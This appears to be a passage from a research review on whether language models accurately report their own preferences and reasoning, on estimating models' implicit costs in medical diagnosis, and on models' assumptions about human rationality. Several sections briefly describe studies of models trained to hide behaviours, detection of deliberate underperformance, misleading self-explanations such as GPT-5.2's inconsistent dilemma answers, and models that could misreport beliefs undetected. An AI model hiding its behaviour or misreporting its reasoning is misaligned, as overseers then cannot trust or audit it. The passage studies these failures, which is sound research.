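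Reports from the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices, meaning the models tended to get the weights backwards. Atkinson and colleagues can only speculate about why. Results also varied between training runs of a single model. Some versions of Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters chose and reported accurately, while others chose just as well but reported poorly. Testing a model's choices is therefore a poor way to judge whether its reports are reliable.

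Atkinson and colleagues traced part of the difference to where the preferences were stored. A language model processes a prompt through a sequence of layers, and the learned preferences took effect five or six layers earlier in the Qwen3 model that reported accurately than in the one that did not. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter model, which had previously failed to report accurately. Its reports became markedly more accurate. Training only later layers did not help. One possible explanation is that the model already has some way of putting preferences into words, but can use it only on preferences that are available in early enough layers.

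They also tested whether the choices and reports depended on the same learned parameters. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, one attached to the accurate reporter and the other to the inaccurate one, with both learning the same new character's choices. For each add-on, they estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical. Similarity averaged 0.34 for add-ons on the accurate reporter and 0.08 for those on the inaccurate one. In a follow-up, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the add-on's effect on the other task returned. Add-ons on the accurate reporter needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share.

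This is the best evidence so far that an accurate report can be linked to the choice it describes, rather than just happening to match it. But the two groups' scores overlap, so a low score does not show that an individual model's reports are unreliable. A stored fact such as "this character dislikes noise" could also influence both the choice and the report. The two would then share a cause, as the test requires, but the model would not be observing its own decision in the sense that Singh and colleagues demand.

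### Other behaviours that training instils

The planted-weights experiment grew out of work on broader tendencies. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned models on risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another of their models, which was trained on insecure computer code and could state "The code I write is insecure". This ability takes very little training to produce. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) induced it with the smallest possible add-on of a standard type, but found that the ability was specific to each task.

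Models often fail to describe what they have learned unless researchers train them to do so. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of a model, each with a known behaviour, such as playing a car mechanic who downplays safety problems. They then trained a single add-on to make any of these versions describe its own behaviour. Without the add-on, Qwen3 models of every size tested described their behaviour correctly in fewer than 10 per cent of answers. With it, the rate was 38 per cent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77 per cent for one with 14 billion.

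The add-on also worked on models unlike those in its training. It produced at least one correct description for 50 of 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a worrying behaviour, though one correct description among many answers is a lenient standard. An AI investigator using the add-on identified the hidden behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. In 15.8 per cent of answers from models with other hidden behaviours, the add-on falsely claimed that the model was deliberately underperforming.

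The low rates without the add-on don't show that the information is missing. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites work in which researchers could read information about a change to a model's activations from the activations themselves, even when the model's own reports about the change were unreliable. Some learned processes may also be harder to describe than a handful of weights. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, researchers trained models on four tasks, including chess puzzles and sorting lists, without letting them write out any reasoning, and the models had difficulty describing how they did the tasks.

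### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

If a model has special access to its own workings, it should predict its own behaviour better than an equally informed outsider can. In 2024 Binder and colleagues found such an advantage when they fine-tuned models to predict their own answers and compared them with other models trained on the same behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later challenge to the view that this advantage comes from special access. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and each model is most similar to itself. The paper concludes that models do predict themselves better, because the predictor and the model it predicts have the same learned concepts, but that this does not show they are aware of their own processing.

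Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the models' behaviour, and the predictions improved substantially. But when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on records of both models' behaviour, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The result may not hold for larger models, since both have about 8 billion parameters and Atkinson and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model of that size could not report its planted weights.

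*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did find an advantage for larger models among the 18 it tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model made a judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted its answer for a second case that differed from the first in at most two features. Seeing the explanation eliminated 11 to 37 per cent of the predictors' errors. Explanations by other models that had reached the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

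Some of the explanations were badly misleading. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked about general tendencies instead of single decisions and reached a more negative conclusion. They measured how often models showed behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and how this varied with the subject of the question, then asked the models to predict those rates. When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.04. Showing a model the exact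 test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself did just as well, at 0.28.

Averaging other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35. That comparison is a little unfair, because an average of many answers is less noisy than one model's answer. But a more direct comparison leads to the same conclusion, because each model's predictions matched its own behaviour (0.27) only slightly better than other models' behaviour (0.25). GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are newer, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller models in the study, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

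These results are compatible with accurate reports of planted weights. A model uses its weight for ceiling height every time it chooses a condo, whereas Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of a model represents a rate across many situations. Because the planted weights are random, a model also can't guess them from general knowledge about AI systems, which seems to have produced most of the correct predictions in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

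When asked about themselves, models showed a favourable bias, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than they did for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training.

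## Separating beliefs from values in medical diagnosis

In the planted-weights experiment, every fact that mattered to a choice was in the prompt, and the researchers had set the weights themselves. A diagnosis is harder to interpret because it depends on both how likely the disease seems and how bad it would be to miss it. A language model that often misses a disease may be underestimating its probability or treating a missed case as a minor error.

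### One diagnosis, two explanations

Suppose a model must call each patient ill or healthy. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient is ill, $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing an illness (a false negative) and $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Calling the patient healthy has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$, and calling the patient ill has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. A model that minimises expected cost therefore diagnoses illness when

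$$p\,c_{FN} > (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{c_{FN}}{c_{FP}} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If the model diagnoses illness when its probability is $p = 0.2$, it must be treating a miss as more than four times as bad as a false alarm. But if it was acting on a probability of 0.4, the same diagnosis implies only that it treats a miss as more than 1.5 times as bad. Someone who sees the diagnosis but not the probability can't tell a strong aversion to missing illness from a high estimate of the risk. Economists call this an identification problem, because more data of the same kind would still fit both explanations.

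When the probabilities are known, we can use many diagnoses to estimate the probability at which the model switches from "healthy" to "ill". That threshold is $c_{FP}/(c_{FP}+c_{FN})$, so a switch at 0.2 corresponds to a cost ratio $c_{FN}/c_{FP}$ of 4. Patients near the threshold are the most informative. A model that sees only patients with a 1 or 99 per cent chance of illness will give the same diagnoses at any cost ratio between 1/99 and 99. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves a general version of this for people making yes-or-no decisions: the more uncertain the problem, the easier it is to identify how they weigh the two kinds of mistake. The result holds even for people who do not decide optimally.

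### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour would not reveal its values without some assumption about how it turns those values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this by splitting an agent into two parts. A reward function scores the agent's possible actions in each situation, and a planner, which includes all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases, turns the reward function into behaviour. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

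When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, some absurd explanations count as very simple. A diagnostic model might have no goal and follow fixed rules. Its only goal might be to give exactly the answers it gives. Or it might have the goal of avoiding those answers and fail every time. Describing any of these explanations takes hardly more code than describing the behaviour itself.

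Every sensible explanation also has an alternative of almost the same length that reverses the model's goal and predicts the same choices. For example, a model that skilfully protects patients behaves exactly like one that has the goal of harming them but always picks the action that serves this goal worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate and that nobody has found a simple way to separate them from human goals. This is weak support, because an intricate explanation can still be the shortest one available. The laws of physics, for example, are intricate but may be the shortest description of what happens in the universe. The mirror-image explanation, which reverses both the goal and the planner, is a harder problem because the reversal adds almost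 nothing to the length of the program.

An observer can rule out such explanations only with what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the agent's goals or rationality that cannot be inferred from its behaviour. In their example, a poker player, Alice, holds a full house that only one hand could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want to win money and think that Bob is unlikely to have that hand. Or she may want to please Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has it. These goals are opposites, but calling is rational under either. Watching her play when she knew Bob's cards would help to show which goal she has, but only if the observer assumes that she plays sensibly.

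Separating a model's beliefs from its values in diagnosis relies mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the model usually picks the action with the lowest expected cost. This rules out the mirror-image explanation, in which the costs are reversed and the model picks the action with the highest expected cost. The second is that the model acts on the probability of disease it states when asked, so the observer can use that probability as $p$.

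### Estimating costs from diagnoses

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used these assumptions to estimate the costs implied by models' diagnoses. The researchers gave each model a short description of a patient, with details such as age group and whether a heart trace was abnormal. They asked for the probability of illness in one conversation and for a diagnosis in another, so that neither answer could influence the other.

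The patients came from four clinical domains. The structural heart disease cases came from hospital heart records, and the diabetes cases from a large US health survey. For fever and colic in children, the researchers used statistical models that clinicians had built. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

The models could also defer, meaning decline to make a diagnosis. This adds a third cost, $c_{\text{defer}}$, which is the same whether or not the patient is ill.

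| Answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ill | $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ |
| Not ill | $p\,c_{FN}$ |
| Defer | $c_{\text{defer}}$ |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 4 and deferring has a loss of 0.5. The answer with the lowest expected loss is "not ill" when the probability of illness is below 12.5 per cent, "defer" when it is between 12.5 and 50 per cent, and "ill" when it is above 50 per cent.

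Real models are less consistent, so Yamin and colleagues used a version of the logistic formula for three answers. If $L_a$ is the expected cost of answer $a$, the chance of giving it is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-L_a/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-L_{a'}/\beta}}$$

The sum runs over all three answers, and $\beta$ sets how random the choices are. At a probability of 20 per cent, the expected costs in the example are 0.8 for "ill", 0.8 for "not ill" and 0.5 for "defer". With $\beta$ equal to 1, the model would defer about 40 per cent of the time and give each of the other answers about 30 per cent of the time. The estimation reverses this calculation and finds the three costs that best fit the stated probabilities and the answers.

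Only the ratios between the costs have a clear meaning. Multiplying all three costs and $\beta$ by ten leaves every probability in the formula unchanged, so we can't tell from the answers whether the costs and the randomness are both large or both small. Yamin and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 1 and reported the cost of a miss and the cost of deferring, each as a ratio to the cost of a false alarm.

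### Fitted costs and stated costs

The researchers also asked each model what the three costs should be, both in general and for particular patients. For each set of costs, they worked out which answer had the lowest expected cost and counted how often the model had given it. The table averages the results over the four domains. For the last column, the researchers included the model's own stated probability in the diagnosis prompt and refitted the costs to the new answers.

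| Model | Fitted costs | Stated costs, in general | Stated costs, for the patient | Fitted costs, own probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% | 85.0% |

The fitted costs reproduced 61 to 82 per cent of the original decisions, while the stated costs reproduced 24 to 60 per cent. The stated cost of a miss relative to a false alarm was usually higher than the models' decisions implied.

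In three of the four domains, the costs Llama stated for individual patients matched more of its decisions than the fitted costs did. In heart disease, the stated costs matched 68 per cent and the fitted costs 49.5 per cent. This can happen because the fitted costs are chosen to make all the answers probable under a partly random rule, but scored by how many decisions exactly match a rule with no randomness. The result also suggests that a single set of costs describes Llama's decisions poorly.

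The wording of the prompts may explain part of the gap for the other models. The models were asked what the costs "should be" in a system for supporting clinical decisions, not what costs they were using. A doctor could sincerely say that a miss should count ten times as much as a false alarm and still not practise that way. The gap is therefore better evidence that models' decisions depart from the values they endorse than that models cannot describe their own decision rules.

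The diagnosis prompt has a different problem. It asked what the model would decide if it had to, but defined "Yes" as meaning that the patient was likely to have the condition. A model that took this definition literally would say yes whenever it thought the probability was above 50 per cent. That threshold would imply that the model considered misses and false alarms equally bad, even if it considered misses much worse.

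Including a probability in the prompt made the models defer less, which raised the fitted cost of deferring. This happened even when the number was the model's own estimate and so added no information about the patient. The prompt did not say where the number came from, so a model could have assumed that it came from a medical test or another expert, in which case relying on it would be reasonable. The researchers detected deferral by asking whether the model could make a decision at all, and the number may also have made it easier to answer yes. Under either explanation, the fitted cost of deferring depends on how the prompt presents the case.

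### Predicting what a new prompt will do

If beliefs and costs are separate parts of a decision, changing one should have a predictable effect while the other stays the same. Yamin and colleagues tested this by telling the models which costs to use. For each set of costs, they totaled the cost of each model's decisions, given the patients' true conditions, and measured how much that total fell after the instruction.

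They predicted the fall by keeping the model's stated probabilities and replacing its fitted costs with the target costs. Across models, domains and targets, the predicted and actual falls had a correlation of 0.56, so the predictions accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in how much the instruction helped.

Most of the error arose because the models did not adopt the target costs exactly. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the target, but some stopped short and others overshot. For GPT-5, they moved away from the target in 12.5 per cent of cases with high reasoning effort and 25 per cent with minimal effort. Using the costs fitted to the decisions made after the instruction raised the correlation to 0.91. This shows that a change in costs, with beliefs held fixed, summarises the instruction's effect well, though the 0.91 is not a forecast because the costs were fitted to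 the same decisions.

Correcting the models' beliefs had less predictable effects. The researchers calculated an accurate probability from the patient data and put it in the prompt. They predicted the benefit by replacing the model's stated probability with the accurate one while keeping the model's fitted costs. The correlation between predicted and actual benefit was −0.26, so the cases predicted to benefit most tended to benefit slightly less than the others. Refitting the costs to the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.75.

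Supplying the accurate probability evidently corrected the models' beliefs and also changed how readily they deferred. An engineer who gives a diagnostic model better risk estimates therefore can't assume that it will keep making the same trade-offs.

### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

All of these estimates assume that a model acts on the probability it states. This assumption was tested in several ways. Adding random errors that averaged about 10 per cent of each probability changed the typical ratio of miss to false-alarm costs by no more than 2.5 per cent. Averaging five statements of each probability changed it by less than 2 per cent. Mentioning costs when asking for the probability typically moved the ratio by 0.12 to 0.20 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 0.59 for Llama.

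These checks deal with noise and wording, but not with a consistent bias. Suppose the probability a model states is always half the one it acts on. If the stated probability is 0.2 and the model acts on 0.4, a researcher who relies on the stated figure would infer a cost ratio above 4 instead of above 1.5. Averaging five stated probabilities would not help, because all five would be too low by the same factor. Adding random errors would not reveal the bias either.

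A companion paper, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026), tested the link between beliefs and decisions more directly, with the same models and domains. It first tested whether the stated probability of illness reflects all the model's information about whether the patient is ill. A model might give many patients a 30 per cent chance of illness but diagnose only some of them as ill. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model's decisions must have used information that the stated probability left out.

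All 16 combinations of model and domain failed this test, though by different amounts. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 5 to 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama. In heart disease the reduction ranged from 10 to 22 per cent and was largest for DeepSeek-R1, so capable models were not always close to passing.

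The second test was whether decisions shift towards actions that suit an ill patient as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others, the evidence was compatible with no shift over part of the range, and in the last, Llama's decisions about fever sometimes shifted the opposite way. Decisions therefore usually change in the expected direction with the stated probabilities, even though these probabilities omit some of what the model uses.

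The model that always states half the probability it acts on could pass both tests, because halving keeps the patients in the same order and loses no information. The researchers acknowledge that passing shows only that a model's behaviour matches that of some rational agent who holds the stated beliefs, and that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs without detection. A fitted cost ratio therefore describes the trade-off the model would be making if it believed the probabilities it stated.

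A model's stated confidence may also partly reflect the decision it is supposed to explain. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the confidence models expressed in an answer was a better predictor of whether they would later commit to it or abstain than of whether it was right. This held for four models that reason before answering and four that do not. Confidence in one's own answer isn't the same as the probability that a patient is ill, but if a similar effect occurs in diagnosis, a model that is reluctant to commit might both state more cautious probabilities and defer more often. The fitted costs would then miss some of its reluctance, because the stated probabilities would already include it.

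Models can also state their uncertainty accurately but fail to adjust their decisions to the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models acted as if errors hardly mattered, even when the penalties were severe. This is compatible with Kumaran's result, since a model can abstain on the questions where it is least confident and still abstain far too rarely when wrong answers are heavily penalized.

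More capable models behave more as if they combine a belief with a decision rule. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), rewording a decision without changing its substance changed the probability at which weaker models switched from one action to another, but this mostly did not happen with the strongest models. According to the paper, stated probabilities are a useful directional measure of belief, but a model may reach its decision without first producing a probability and then applying a rule to it.

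### When a model almost always defers

Several of the fitted costs in the diagnosis study are uninformative because in some settings the models deferred on nearly every patient and the estimated cost of deferring fell close to zero.

If a model defers on every patient, its choices show that it expected a lower loss from deferring than from either diagnosis, but almost nothing about how it weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. Suppose every patient has between a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of illness, and the model assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 0.05 to deferring. Diagnosing illness then has an expected loss of at least 0.1. Calling a patient healthy has an expected loss of at least 0.1 if the model assigns a loss of 1 to a miss, and at least 1 if it assigns a loss of 10. The model should defer on every patient in both cases, so its answers can't show whether it treats a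 miss as equal to a false alarm or ten times as bad.

A high score in the earlier table can hide this problem, because a model that always gives the same answer is easy to predict. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, the fitted costs reproduced 98.6 per cent of decisions and the stated costs reproduced none, probably because the model almost always deferred. In the companion paper, its diabetes decisions did not improve predictions of who was ill, as one would expect if they hardly varied. Without diabetes, the model's average score would fall from 82 to 77 per cent for fitted costs and rise from 24 to 32 per cent for the costs it stated in general. The gap would shrink by about a quarter but still be large.

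Deferral also removes the most useful decisions. Laidlaw and Russell's result implies that uncertain cases reveal the most about how someone weighs the two errors, and a cautious model is most likely to defer in those cases.

### Emergency referrals without deferral

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, July 2026) tested newer models on 1,248 patient descriptions. Each was written from the patient's point of view and ended by asking whether to go to the emergency room now. The models had to answer yes or no, with no option to defer. This question is about what to do, so it avoids the ambiguity of asking whether an illness is likely. As before, the researchers asked for the probability in a separate conversation.

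They tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each at three levels of reasoning. A single threshold on the stated probability generally reproduced 80 to 100 per cent of a model's decisions. Easy cases probably explain some of that success, since doctors had been unsure about the need for emergency care in only 448 of the 1,248 descriptions. When the prompt didn't mention costs, all the models treated a missed emergency as worse than an unnecessary visit, but how much worse varied widely with the model and how long it reasoned. A hospital that switched models could therefore unintentionally change how it weighs missed emergencies against unnecessary visits.

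The newer models also better followed instructions about how to weigh errors. In different prompts, the researchers told the models to treat a missed emergency as anywhere from a hundredth to a hundred times as serious as an unnecessary visit. GPT-5.4 followed these ratios closely, even with minimal reasoning. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but less than instructed, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted unless they reasoned before answering.

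Yamin and colleagues set out to explain a failure in ChatGPT Health, a consumer service. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that it recognised only 48 per cent of clear emergencies, while wrongly sending about 10 per cent of other patients to the emergency room. The service reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, which Yamin and colleagues found was good at ranking patients by risk. For a randomly chosen emergency and non-emergency, the model gave the emergency the higher probability at least 95 per cent of the time. Telling it that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50 per cent, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The researchers concluded that much of the failure came from an implicit preference against sending people to hospital, not from poor medical knowledge.

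Their own estimates of how the models weigh errors make that conclusion less certain. Given the probabilities it stated, GPT-5-mini already treated a miss as worse than a false alarm, as did the other models. A model with that preference will overlook an emergency only if it gives the patient a low probability of needing care. Most of the models stated poorly calibrated probabilities, so the patients they put at, say, 20 per cent did not need emergency care 20 per cent of the time. Someone who takes GPT-5-mini's probabilities literally would therefore attribute many of the missed emergencies to its beliefs, while someone who trusts only the order in which it ranks patients could attribute them to its values. Testing the service itself can't settle this, because the version that failed is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions.

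A hospital could improve its referrals without knowing which explanation is right. Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The hospital can then find the referral threshold, set on the model's stated probability, that would have led to the least total harm in that sample, and use it for new patients. If the model's probabilities are consistently too low, the threshold will be lower to compensate. The method fails if the model ranks patients badly, or if the relation between its stated probabilities and real emergencies changes after the review.

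## The assumption that people choose rationally

A language model that advises people, or acts for them, needs some idea of how they choose. If it assumes that they choose more rationally than they do, it will predict their choices badly and may make choices for them that they would not make. Researchers have looked for this implicit assumption mainly in choices between gambles, because they can calculate the rational choice and compare it with what people chose.

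### Expected value

Suppose someone can either take 40 pounds for certain or toss a coin for 100 pounds. The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For the coin toss, that is

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 0 = 50$$

A person who always picks the higher expected value will therefore toss the coin. Many people would take the 40.

Taking the 40 can be rational. Economists usually call a choice rational if it maximises expected utility, which replaces each payoff with its worth to the chooser. If the worth of money to someone grows with the square root of the amount, the sure 40 is worth about 6.3 to them and the coin toss only 5. People who depart from expected value may therefore be cautious rather than mistaken.

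### Predicting which gamble people choose

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared models' predictions with a dataset of human choices between pairs of gambles. They used 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They asked the models to predict one person's choice, to predict the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, or to choose as if they were participants. The models either gave only an answer or wrote a chain of thought first.

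The table shows how closely the models' predictions of one person's choice correlated with expected value and with people's actual choices. Liu and colleagues tested Claude 3 Opus only with a chain of thought, to save money.

| Model | With expected value, answer only | With expected value, chain of thought | With people, answer only | With people, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
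| Llama-3-70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.76 | – | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. The paper's error figures imply that GPT-4o, when it reasoned before answering, predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97 per cent of problems, while people favoured it in about 74 per cent.

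The models made a different mistake when they answered without a chain of thought. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of human choice to GPT-4 Turbo's answers in this condition. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually treated probabilities correctly but sometimes ignored them. The evidence that models assume people choose rationally therefore comes from models that reasoned before answering.

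Asking a model to predict one person's choice can also exaggerate how rational the model assumes people are, because a forecaster who believes that 70 per cent of people will toss the coin should predict "toss" for each of them. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for percentages, and the pattern remained. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's percentages correlated with expected value at 0.85 and with people's choices at about 0.6.

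The payment rule makes expected value a doubtful standard for some problems. According to the prompt, participants received a tenth of their winnings as a bonus and paid nothing if they lost. Suppose one machine pays a sure 20 dollars, while the other is equally likely to pay 50 or lose 30. The sure machine has the higher expected value (20 dollars against 10), but the risky one has the higher expected bonus (2.50 dollars against 2). A participant who worked this out and chose the risky machine would count as less rational by the expected value standard.

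### Inferring what people want from what they choose

Liu and colleagues also ran the task in reverse, asking models to infer a person's preferences from their choices. They took 47 choices from an earlier psychology experiment, in which a person picks one of several bags of sweets. Someone who takes a single black sweet over a bag of four others probably likes black sweets a lot, while someone who takes the only bag on offer reveals very little about their tastes. Human judges had ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one sweet. The models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers combined the results into a ranking.

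With chain-of-thought reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking and at 0.95 with the ranking from a formal model of rational inference. That model assumes that people usually pick the bag whose contents they value most, then calculates which preferences would make the observed choice probable. GPT-4o's correlation with the human judges fell to 0.65 when it answered without reasoning. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation was 0.87 with reasoning.

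Liu and colleagues conclude that models, like people, expect others to choose rationally, and so misjudge how people actually choose. This would explain why a model's account of human behaviour can seem right to a reader even when it is wrong.

However, the two tasks involve different kinds of rationality. The sweets task requires only the assumption that people tend to choose what they like, which a model could make without expecting anyone to maximise expected value. Someone who takes the sure 40 because they dislike risk is choosing what they like. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the gambles, either. They cite earlier work in which people expected others to have the same attitude to risk as their own, but weaker, so human forecasters may lean towards expected value much less than GPT-4o did.

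### Predicting the person or solving the gamble

The models may have calculated which gamble was better, without accounting for how people choose, and given that answer whoever the question was about. GPT-4o's answers correlated with expected value at 0.94 when it predicted someone else's choice and at 0.93 when it chose as a participant, as we would expect if it was solving the same problem both times.

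The prompt encouraged this assumption by saying that the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that predicted the person would choose the option with the higher expected value may have been relying on that stated goal. A paired edit that removed this phrase would show how much of the result depends on it.

One control suggests that the models took some account of the chooser. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o that the chooser was a monkey, the correlation between its predictions and expected value was 0.87, compared with 0.96–0.97 for men and women of various ages. Its predictions for the monkey were also closer to what people had actually chosen. But 0.87 is still implausibly high for a monkey, which can't read the odds. GPT-4o seems to have worked out the expected values and then adjusted its answer a little for the chooser.

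To separate the two explanations, researchers could change the model's own attitude to risk and leave the description of the stranger unchanged. They might instruct the model to prefer safe options when it chooses for itself, check that it does, and then ask it to predict the stranger's choices. If the predictions also become cautious, the model is projecting its own choice onto the stranger. If the predictions still follow expected value, the model either holds a separate assumption about people or is still calculating which option has the higher expected value. Adding a record in which the stranger always took the sure amount would help to distinguish these two possibilities, because a model that only calculates expected value would ignore the record.

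### Guessing games

In a guessing game, a model can't choose well without some view of how the other players will choose. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If they all pick 33, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their number, but real players stop well before reaching it.

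In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models the rules and opponents from 16 such experiments and collected 50 guesses from each model in each experiment. They conclude that models tend to treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. The table shows the average guesses in four of the experiments. The winning number is the fraction multiplied by the average human guess.

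| Opponents and fraction | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, one-half | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, two-thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
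| Game theory conference, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Every model guessed lower than the average student, but so would a player who understood students perfectly, because the winning number is below the students' average. A model overestimates its opponents only if its guess is below the winning number, which is true of 11 of the 20 average guesses in the table. Llama's average was below the winning number in every game, while GPT-4o's was above it in three of the four. The evidence that models overestimate how strategically people play is therefore good for some models and weak for others.

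The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents. If the models took this as an instruction to imitate a student, the human average is the right comparison, and all five portrayed students as more strategic than they are.

The two-player version is useful for testing whether models solve the problem. When the fraction is below one, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice against anyone. None of the models reliably found this solution. Their average guesses ranged from 19 to 26 against economics students and from 1 to 20 against conference audiences, and every model guessed lower against the conference audiences. The description of the players affected the models' choices, even though it should have made no difference.

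Other studies found weaker strategic reasoning in the models. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, models playing the guessing game reasoned through fewer steps than human subjects. Differences between models may explain some of this conflict. Alekseenko and colleagues found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 47 in the first game above, while one with 405 billion averaged 21. Humans also did better in *Not Yet*, by Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), where players divided 100 campaign trips among nine states and tried to win more states than their opponent. People submitted all ten of the best strategies, even when models had submitted as many entries as people.

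### How biases change with model size

If a model predicts people's choices from what it would do itself, its own biases become its assumptions about them. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that psychologists had used to reveal human biases, six about preferences and ten about beliefs.

A pair of preference questions shows a bias that caution alone can't explain. People first imagine receiving 1,000 dollars and choose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of another 1,000. Most take the sure 500. They then imagine receiving 2,000 and choose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Most now take the gamble. Yet both questions offer the same final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Someone who chooses differently is responding to whether the outcomes are described as gains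 or losses, which violates expected utility theory.

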